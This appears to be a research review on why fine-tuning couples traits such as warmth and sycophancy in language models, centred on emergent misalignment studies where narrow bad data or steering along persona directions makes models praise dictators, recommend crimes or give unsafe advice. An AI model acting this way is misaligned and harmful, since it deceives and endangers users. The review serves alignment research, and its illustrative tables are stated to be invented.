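Suppose training on warm, agreeable answers has made a model both warmer and more sycophantic. A researcher writes two new sets of answers. One is warm but corrects users' false beliefs, and the other agrees with users in a flat tone. The researcher then trains four copies of the same starting model: one on neither set, one on each set alone, and one on both. The researcher adds neutral answers where needed so that every copy trains on the same number of examples, then measures both traits in all four copies.

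The rates in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is a warmth score out of 100, and the second is the share of sycophantic answers.

| Training data | Separate causes | Shared mechanism | Warmth causes sycophancy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 / 10% | 30 / 10% | 30 / 10% | 30 / 10% |
| Warm only | 60 / 10% | 60 / 25% | 60 / 25% | 60 / 10% |
| Agreeing only | 30 / 40% | 45 / 40% | 30 / 40% | 30 / 15% |
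| Both | 60 / 40% | 75 / 55% | 60 / 55% | 60 / 45% |

If the two traits have separate causes, each set of answers changes only the trait it targets. If they share a mechanism, either set changes both. If warmth causes sycophancy but not the reverse, the warm answers change both traits, while the agreeing answers change only sycophancy and leave warmth at 30.

In the last column, neither set does much to sycophancy alone, but together they raise it a lot. The size of such an interaction is

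I = y(both) − y(warm only) − y(agreeing only) + y(neither)

which is 45 − 10 − 15 + 10 = 30 points here and zero in the other columns. This could happen if the model learned to agree mainly when its tone is warm. Hahm and colleagues found something close to a pure interaction, since the character's second behavior appeared only in models that had received both the documents about the character and the later fine-tuning.

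An average effect can hide an interaction. Adding the warm answers raises sycophancy by an average of 15 points in both the "shared mechanism" and "interaction" columns, but in the "interaction" column the rise is zero without the agreeing answers and 30 points with them. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, found a real case when combining five changes to the design and training of a small language model. One change, adding a component called an attention gate, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 on its own but made almost no difference on average across combinations with the other changes.

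The interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose the warm answers triple the odds of a sycophantic response and the agreeing answers multiply them by six, whether or not the other set is in the data. Starting from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the warm answers give 25%, the agreeing answers 40%, and both together 67%. The formula then gives an interaction of 12 points, although there is no interaction in log-odds. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

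This design requires examples that carry one trait without the other, but sometimes every example carries both. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a common cause, the intent of the people who built the dataset. They had asked for hidden vulnerabilities written as if by a malicious programmer, so every example contained both insecure code and a malicious character. The effects of the two cannot be separated using that dataset alone, just as association data cannot separate the effects of two gene variants that always occur together. Researchers can instead make new data that keep one part and change the other. When the original experimenters kept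 the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

A two-by-two design can also cross whole stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's, three times per combination. It then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a question mentions an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. This is about as close as anyone has come to recombination in language models, because it pairs each model's pretraining with the other's instruction data. The result suggests that the biases originate mainly in pretraining, although the two models also differ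 in size. The experiment can't show whether any two of the biases share a mechanism.

### Removing a direction and adding it

To test whether a direction v of length 1 is necessary for a coupling, researchers remove it from the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Researchers can use projection to remove the component along a direction v from the model's activations. If both traits fall, the model was using v for both. Researchers can also take a model that never had the training being studied and steer it along v, increasing the strength α in steps. If both traits rise with α, v can produce both. Very large values of α break the model's language, so researchers also need to check that its answers remain coherent.

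In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used both tests on a small set of directions associated with reckless and careful speakers. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment. A mechanism may therefore be necessary for a trait to form but much less necessary afterwards, although removing the directions after fine-tuning may simply be a weaker operation.

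A direction found from mixed examples can pass both tests without any shared mechanism. Suppose warmth and sycophancy have separate directions a and b, each of length 1 and at right angles. If every warm example is also agreeable to the same degree, subtracting the average activations gives v = (a + b)/√2, and adding v raises both traits. Now take activations with strength x along a and y along b. Removing v leaves

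xa + yb − ((x + y)/2)(a + b) = ((x − y)/2)(a − b)

which is zero when x equals y, so both traits disappear together. This is the same mistake as treating a marker between two genes as one gene with two effects. Researchers can avoid it by finding the direction from examples that differ only in warmth, and then testing what it does to sycophancy.

Finding that removal has no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may have another route to the same behavior. Training can create one. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that when training penalizes a concept's direction, the concept can move to a different direction or survive in a form that a simple detector misses. In most of their settings, a new detector fitted to the trained model found the concept again. They also distinguish what a model encodes from what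 it relies on. For example, a model that screens résumés may encode an applicant's gender without using it in its decision. Similarly, reading both warmth and sycophancy off one direction doesn't show that the direction causes either.

### Holding one trait's output fixed

To check whether a mutation shortens life through its effect on blood pressure, geneticists compare people with similar blood pressure. In a language model, researchers can set the intermediate trait themselves by writing the first sentence of the answer and letting the model continue.

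Suppose, again with invented rates, that a model endorses users' false beliefs 10% of the time before warmth training and 25% after it. When the researcher makes both versions continue from the same neutral opening, the rates are 10% and 13%. The opening accounted for 12 points of the 15-point rise, so warmth was causing most of the increase in sycophancy. If the rates had stayed at 10% and 25%, the opening would have made no difference. The researcher can also test the other direction by giving the original model a warm opening that takes no position on the belief and seeing whether its rate rises toward 25%.

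If the rise persists when the answer begins with a fixed, neutral opening, a shared mechanism could explain it, but so could warmth later in the answer. Asking for a one-word verdict right after the opening leaves little room for later warmth. A harder problem is that a model trained to be warm rarely starts in a neutral tone, and may behave oddly when it has to continue from a neutral opening.

### Leaving out one ingredient

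When a release combines several changes, its developer can retrain the model once for each change, leaving that change out. If leaving out one change removes the extra warmth and leaving out another removes the extra sycophancy, the two traits had separate causes. If leaving out a single change removes both, that change may act through a shared mechanism or may itself contain two causes. To find out which, the developer can split the change and run the two-by-two design on its parts.

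This method misses ingredients that can substitute for each other. If two datasets could each make the model sycophantic on its own, leaving out either one changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Testing every combination would reveal this, but five ingredients already need 32 training runs. Sengupta instead trained a balanced selection of 16 combinations. Using fewer combinations causes aliasing, where two different effects produce exactly the same pattern in the selected runs. In Sengupta's design, the interaction between any two changes is indistinguishable from the joint interaction of the other three. Repeating the same runs doesn't help, because only new combinations can separate the two effects.

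### Controls

Any large enough push on a model's activations may disrupt its behavior, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random ones. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) did this in *SteerCheck* with a direction that made the model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted each push until it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts about equally. None of 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the chosen one. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the chosen one, so this comparison rules out general disruption but not a related cause, such as a tendency to contradict the user.

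Luo and colleagues built control directions from the same examples by swapping the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers in randomly chosen pairs. Four of the 320 controls beat the real direction, which was enough for the real direction to fail their strict test. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the real direction, so they were partly copies of it. A good report of a steering experiment should give these cosines along with the result.

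Training a control model on harmless data from the same domain helps separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tuned model scored higher for harmfulness than the model it started from. Without a control trained on secure code, a researcher might attribute such a rise to insecure code. How much the control matters can depend on the measure. Nadaf trained models on harmful and harmless advice from four domains. On a measure of the likelihood a model assigned to prewritten misaligned answers, the harmless advice had almost as large an effect as the harmful advice (115 compared with 128). But when the models wrote their own answers, judges counted 26.9% as misaligned after training on harmful advice and only 1.0% after training on harmless advice.

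Repeating the training with several random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples, guards against mistaking luck for a coupling. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that one small model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. With only one run per condition, chance could therefore create or hide an effect of several points. Repetition can also reveal real effects that a single run misses. Sengupta's first estimate of the noise, from one run per combination, was about six times too high, and several small interactions could be seen only after a second seed was added.

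Varying only the fine-tuning seed may not be enough to tell the two causes apart. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes seven pretraining runs that differed only in their seed, each followed by 14 fine-tuning runs. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned models generalized, so fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model may reveal little about what would happen in another. In the same paper, recombining the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds showed that good results depended on the combination, and neither part alone reproduced a seed's success. Not every cause in a network can therefore be transferred to another model on its own, as a gene can be between organisms.

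Results from models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave may not carry over to other models, even when the experiment is well controlled. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that what researchers can find inside such models depends strongly on the training method. A link between traits that researchers created in the laboratory could therefore work differently from one that arose by accident in a commercial model.

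| Design | If the causes are separate | If the mechanism is shared | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one trait at a time | Only the trained trait changes | Both traits change, whichever one the data target | The "single-trait" data may contain traces of the other trait |
| Remove a direction | One trait falls | Both fall | A direction found from mixed examples imitates a shared mechanism |
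| Add the direction to an untouched model | One trait rises | Both rise | A strong push may use a route the model normally doesn't |
| Hold one trait's output fixed | The other trait's rise remains | The other trait's rise remains | Detects only whether one trait causes the other |
| Leave out one ingredient | Different omissions remove different traits | One omission removes both | Ingredients may substitute for each other, or contain two causes |

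## Do persona features make distant behaviors change together?

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad examples can make it behave harmfully in many other areas. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the best-studied coupling in language models. Many researchers explain it by a shared mechanism. They think a model contains persona features, which are directions in its activations that correspond to kinds of character. They argue that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a bad character, which then affects the model's answers on every topic. Other researchers explain the same behavior without referring to a character.

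### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As Nadaf recounts, the model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how far the behavior spreads, because researchers tend to select questions that show an effect.

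Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the spread. The new context changed what the examples implied about whoever wrote the code. Someone who secretly puts a security hole in a customer's program is malicious or careless, while someone who writes one for a class is being helpful. This made it plausible that the model had learned something about character.

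Training data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, using a score that rewarded incorrect answers. One score per answer carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training drew on a representation the model already had.

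### From a description to a direction

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) automated the subtraction that researchers use to find steering directions. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For the trait "evil", the model answers questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be kind. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Researchers can steer the model with this vector, or monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along it. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors, which could account for emergent misalignment.

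A persona vector, like any direction found from mixed examples, can reflect other differences between the two sets of answers, such as rudeness or length. The method finds only traits that someone thought to describe.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues started instead from what fine-tuning had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

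The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by assigning the model a role. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It had already risen in models trained on data that was only 5% bad, although those models scored zero for misalignment.

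In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

One feature can therefore affect many behaviors, but no single feature controls all of GPT-4o's bad behavior. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models fine-tuned on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. This resembles the pattern in yeast, where a typical gene affects a cluster of related traits and has no effect on most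 others.

Wang and colleagues chose these features by looking at models that were already misaligned and checking which features changed the misalignment score. A feature chosen this way could describe misaligned answers well even if fine-tuning didn't produce those answers through it.

### Directions extracted before the training

Nadaf addressed this problem by extracting persona directions from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and saving them before running the fine-tuning experiments that would test them.

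Nadaf extracted the directions by having the model write an answer under a neutral instruction and then process that answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answer's words are identical both times, any difference in the activations reflects the speaker's described character. Nadaf used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports) and kept the four directions in each domain that best captured the differences.

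To find out whether the domains shared directions, Nadaf measured the overlap between each two sets:

overlap = (1/4) Σ (q_i · r_j)²

where q_i and r_j are the directions in the two sets, each of length 1, and the sum runs over all 16 pairs. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space. For random sets in this model's 5,120 dimensions, it averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Between domains, the persona directions had an average overlap of 0.51. That is more than 600 times the random value, though still some way from identical. Directions for writing style overlapped even more between domains (0.80), because a formal tone is much the same in medicine as in code. However, the persona directions that the domains shared were mostly distinct from the shared style directions, with an overlap of only 0.18.

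Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice while removing the persona directions at three layers. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Nadaf stopped removing the directions before testing, so the fall reflects what the weights had learned. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. With the persona directions removed, the rate also stayed near zero when Nadaf trained for twice as long (0.02%) and when the training data gave reckless advice about extreme sports instead (0.0%).

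In the injection experiment, Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model's activations at the same three layers, without any fine-tuning. The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the activations at each layer, so at α = 0.3 the vector is 30% as long as a typical activation.

| Push (α) | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent answers, persona direction |
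|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 5% |

At α = 0.5, few of the model's answers still made sense, and 87% of those that did were misaligned, so the drop there doesn't mean that the model recovered.

Removing the directions from an already misaligned model while it answered lowered the rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% reduction (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a reduction from 21% to 10% after removing a misaligned model's own persona direction. In this family of models, removing persona directions can therefore eliminate roughly a third to a half of the behavior once a model has learned it.

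### The trained behavior disappeared too

Nadaf had required in advance that the rate at which the model gave reckless financial advice, as it had been trained to do, stay within 5 percentage points of its original level. The rate fell from 90.2% to zero when the persona directions were absent during training.

A shared mechanism predicts this result. If one component produces recklessness about money and about everything else, removing it should remove both. But the same result would follow if the removal kept the model from learning from the bad examples, because the model would then have nothing to generalize. In that case, the fall from 27.7% to zero would show that the model needs these directions to learn to give bad advice, but not that they cause the bad advice to spread from finance to other topics.

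The measurements can't settle this because the same judge scored both behaviors on the same 0-to-100 scale, counting a financial answer as reckless below 50 and an answer on another topic as misaligned below 30. Anything that gives every answer a high score therefore reduces both rates to zero. For the same reason, it means little that a model trained on harmless data kept its trained behavior perfectly under the same removal. Nadaf did not ask the model to play a reckless adviser, which would have tested whether it could still portray a bad character.

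The random control has a related weakness. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry less than 0.1% of the activations' squared length on average, while the persona directions carry much more. Removing any four heavily used directions might interfere with learning. Nadaf did not run a fairer control, which would remove equally used directions unrelated to character. Nadaf did rule out a narrower explanation, that the persona directions worked only because they overlap with the direction for the model's normal assistant character. The misaligned share was still zero when that overlap was removed first.

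Removing the directions during training is therefore weaker evidence for a specific shared mechanism than it looks from the numbers. The injection result doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on learning. Injecting a direction extracted from descriptions of a reckless speaker made the model reckless on many unrelated topics, which is what pleiotropy means here, although it is unsurprising that such a direction causes some recklessness. Removing the directions after training shows that a fine-tuned model uses them, though probably not only them. All of these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters and one method of fine-tuning.

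### Do separately trained models use the same directions?

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that already exists, models trained on different bad data should change in the same way. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. The similarity between the changes in their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Training on bad financial advice also made the model more likely to prefer misaligned answers to medical questions. Training on bad medical advice had the same effect on financial questions, but it was about a fifth as large.

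But all three datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) included data in other formats and found much less agreement. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. For medical advice and insecure code, the average was −0.04, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

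Li and colleagues then removed these directions from the medical model. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. They also rewrote datasets in a different format with the same content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If the model responded only to what the content implied about the writer, the format should have mattered much less.

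Drake and Eberstadt give some evidence on the other side. They took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% when they added random directions. The effect is small, but it shows that the direction can work outside the model it came from. Together, these results suggest that models trained on similar bad advice share a mechanism, while training on insecure code may work through a partly different one.

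### Side effects that add up

Training adjusts a model in whatever directions reduce errors on the training examples, and some of those directions may also affect unrelated behavior. On what Nadaf calls the accumulation account, broad misalignment is a collection of these side effects and does not come from a single character. This account predicts that removing one small set of directions should make little difference. The fall to zero after such a removal is therefore evidence against it, subject to the doubts about what the removal did.

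Nadaf also looked at the first step of training. In 69% of 75 groups of unrelated questions, the insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly harder than the same code with an educational purpose did. So a link to the writer's apparent intent existed before training had changed the model. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets produced, and ordinary harmless conversations pushed harder than insecure code did. Most of the movement at the first step had nothing to do with bad intent, much as the accumulation account would predict.

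After the full training, the difference between the two datasets did not appear in the model's answers. Judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so their most important control did not replicate in this model.

Nadaf's last argument against accumulation is that if bad data from several domains all point to the same character, spreading a fixed amount of it over more domains should have a stronger effect. Nadaf trained one model on four domains at once and compared it with the sum of the changes from training on each domain separately. On a measure of how likely the model was to produce prewritten misaligned answers, the joint training had a larger effect, by about a tenth of the total. But the difference reversed when the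 measure also took account of prewritten good answers, and judges could not reliably tell the four-domain model from the average single-domain one, so the experiment only weakly supports a shared character.

The loss of earlier safety training, which would let a model drift back toward the base model, can't fully explain why fine-tuning makes it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the drift toward the base model was nearly perpendicular to the movement along the persona direction. The drift was large but not specific to misalignment.

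### Neighbors in a crowded space

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Training that strengthens a feature for bad medical advice would then also strengthen features with similar directions, which might include one for encouraging crime. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues find that the distance between features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

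Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for questions instead of features. They took 822 real questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the original model's activations to measure how far each was from the training data. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because they averaged the scores over groups of questions and used the layer with the highest correlation. In three of the four datasets, though not in insecure code, open-ended questions were also closer to the training data, and such questions may simply leave more room for harm.

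Li and colleagues argue that this pattern is incompatible with a general evil persona. When they instructed four models to be evil, without any fine-tuning, distance made almost no difference on average (a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 in the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code). This rules out the crudest version of the persona account, in which training replaces the model's whole character with an evil one. But the models varied a lot. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

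Defenders of the persona account could also reply that an instruction applies equally to every question, while fine-tuning teaches the model to adopt the character in situations like the training examples. A shared direction could therefore be strongly active on questions similar to those examples and weakly active on distant ones. Researchers could check this by measuring the toxic persona feature's activity on questions at different distances from the training examples. If its activity falls as harmful answers become less frequent, distance describes when the shared mechanism operates and is not an alternative explanation.

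### The easier lesson

A model that gives bad medical advice could have learned to be harmful in general or only about medicine. Both versions would do well on the training examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that training favors the general version because it has lower error. The narrow version has to learn both the harmful behavior and to limit it to medicine.

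This is compatible with persona features, which Nadaf suggests may be the reason the general solution is easier. If the model already has a direction for a reckless speaker, training can strengthen it easily, whereas the model would have to learn a habit confined to medicine from scratch. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that strengthening a bad character makes both the bad training answers and the character's other behavior more likely.

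Drake and Eberstadt tested this idea by varying how much of the model could change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains a much smaller set of additions. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a small addition relies on the ready-made character as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit without it. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers, which they attribute to the advice data being closer to the character.

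The explanation may not hold outside this family of models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both became broadly misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

Another of Drake and Eberstadt's results shows that training can depend strongly on the persona direction. When they trained a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from that direction, the misaligned share rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions did not raise it. Nadaf reports their explanation that the weights learn to compensate for the constant steering by pushing the model back toward the bad character, and that this push remains when the steering stops. Conversely, Chen and colleagues found that steering a model toward a bad trait during training can keep it from acquiring the trait. Both results are easier to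 explain if training uses the persona direction than if the direction only describes the outcome.

### Characters that blur together

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked four models to answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters, ten times per item. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale more often. In GPT-4o, the share of extreme answers rose from 19% to 73%, while training on secure code raised it to 48%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, with a measure of consistency falling by 75% on average.

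Costa and Vicente checked whether the models had become less capable. None showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a task that used the same response format but didn't involve playing a character. They also recorded Qwen3-235B's activations while it played 1,000 characters. The activations varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, especially in the last layers.

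However, much of the damage isn't specific to harmful data. Training on secure code lowered the consistency measure by 60%, so harmful content accounts for only 15 percentage points of the fall. Questionnaires are also a poor guide to a model's behavior, and a habit of choosing extreme ratings could appear without any change in the characters. More importantly, blurring alone doesn't explain why the answers become harmful and not just erratic. Costa and Vicente suggest that a model may shift toward a darker character and lose the distinctions between characters at the same time, so they don't offer blurring as a full replacement for the persona account.

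### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how stable the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the bad advice made the model misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had come from the difference in answer length.

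They also looked for the sudden turn in the weights that earlier work had reported at the moment misalignment appeared. They saw a turn early in training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior or recur in later rounds. They conclude that current evidence may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is.

Nadaf replies that the length difference came from the good answers Rao and colleagues generated, not from the data earlier researchers used to produce misalignment. Matching the lengths removed the immunity but not the misalignment. Nadaf adds that comparing successive checkpoints reveals only correlations, and that Rao and colleagues neither removed a direction nor compared the result with a random one. Both replies seem right. The criticism about length applies more to claims about how easily models recover, including the finding by Wang and colleagues that about 120 examples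 of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o. That result may still be sound, since good health advice worked almost as well, but it needs a check for length.

A larger comparison confirms that the effect exists and that its size varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They tested each model only on topics outside its training data. For each behavior, they calculated

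Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of bad answers, so Δ = 1 means that every answer became bad. The average was 0.23 after harmful training and −0.02 after training on harmless answers, mostly to the same prompts. But the averages for individual models ran from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed at all.

The eight behaviors mostly rose and fell together. A single common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and deception was the main exception. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before looking for common factors, so the remaining variation came from differences between the eight models. The correlation could therefore arise without a shared mechanism, because anything that makes one model easier to change than another will move all eight scores together. For example, the researchers suspect that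 the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's network unchanged, which would keep every score low whether or not the behaviors share a cause.

Domingues and colleagues also note that supporters of the rival accounts have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the accounts directly against each other. A fair test would repeat Nadaf's removal and injection experiments on several of these models, with both code and advice as training data. If the same directions controlled both kinds of misalignment, a shared character would be the most likely explanation. If each kind depended on its own directions, as Li and colleagues found in Olmo, the term "emergent misalignment" would cover several different couplings.

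## How far does training one trait move another?

When two traits are coupled, a developer also needs to know how strongly, to predict how far training one will move the other. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in a simpler case, where they teach a model a trait on one topic and see how much of it appears on other topics.

### One trait on several topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that either gave unsafe advice or were sycophantic. The training questions for unsafe advice were about medicine or extreme sports. The researchers then counted unsafe answers on the trained topic and on others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs. They repeated the training with many settings, so some models learned the behavior thoroughly and others hardly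 at all.

Percentages are awkward for comparing such runs because they can't go below 0 or above 100, so Mukherjee and colleagues used the probit transform. If every answer has a hidden recklessness score, the scores follow a bell curve, and answers that score above a fixed threshold are unsafe, then the probit of the unsafe rate is how many standard deviations the average score lies above the threshold. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 16% has a probit of about −1.

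In these units, the rates on two topics lie roughly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), p_trained is the rate on the trained topic, and p_new is the rate on a topic absent from the training data. The slope β is how many standard deviations the new topic moves when the trained topic moves by one.

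When training could adjust every layer, all five models lay close to the same line for each pair of topics. For medicine and DIY, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Most training settings only moved a model along its line. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and by at most 0.13 across different amounts of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. These methods can reduce how often a model gives unsafe DIY advice, but mainly because it also learns less of the medical behavior.

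The choice of layers made a bigger difference. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the bottom three layers, which process the text first, and 0.37 when they trained only the top three. The table shows what these slopes imply for an invented starting point where 16% of medical answers and 5% of DIY answers are unsafe.

| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, bottom layers (β = 0.63) | Unsafe DIY answers, top layers (β = 0.37) |
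|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 84% | 35% | 18% |
| 98% | 61% | 30% |

Even with a fixed slope, the change in percentage points can vary. With the bottom layers, a 14-point rise in medicine, from 84% to 98%, comes with a 26-point rise in DIY. The choice of layers also matters little until the model has learned the behavior well. Comparisons of actual runs with nearly equal rates on the trained topic show the same pattern. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the top layers lowered the rate on the new topic by a median of 2 points, but the median difference was 28 points where at least half of the answers on the trained topic were unsafe.

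To test whether the line applies to new models, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with a version of R² that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the fifth model's own average. The median score was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. But 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer could use the line for a rough forecast but would still need to test the model.

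The judge's scoring instructions affect the rates more than the slopes. The same set of medical and DIY answers was 25.4% unsafe under the researchers' own instructions and 4.3% unsafe under those from the original work on emergent misalignment. Both sets of instructions gave roughly straight lines, with steeper slopes for the bottom layers.

After training on one topic, the rate of sycophancy on a new topic was about the same as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. The form of the questions may be a simpler explanation. In the examples they print from both the legal and the medical data, the user gives a name and then states a false belief, starting with "I believe that". If the questions on other topics have the same form, a model could be sycophantic on those topics too just by learning to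 agree whenever it sees that form.

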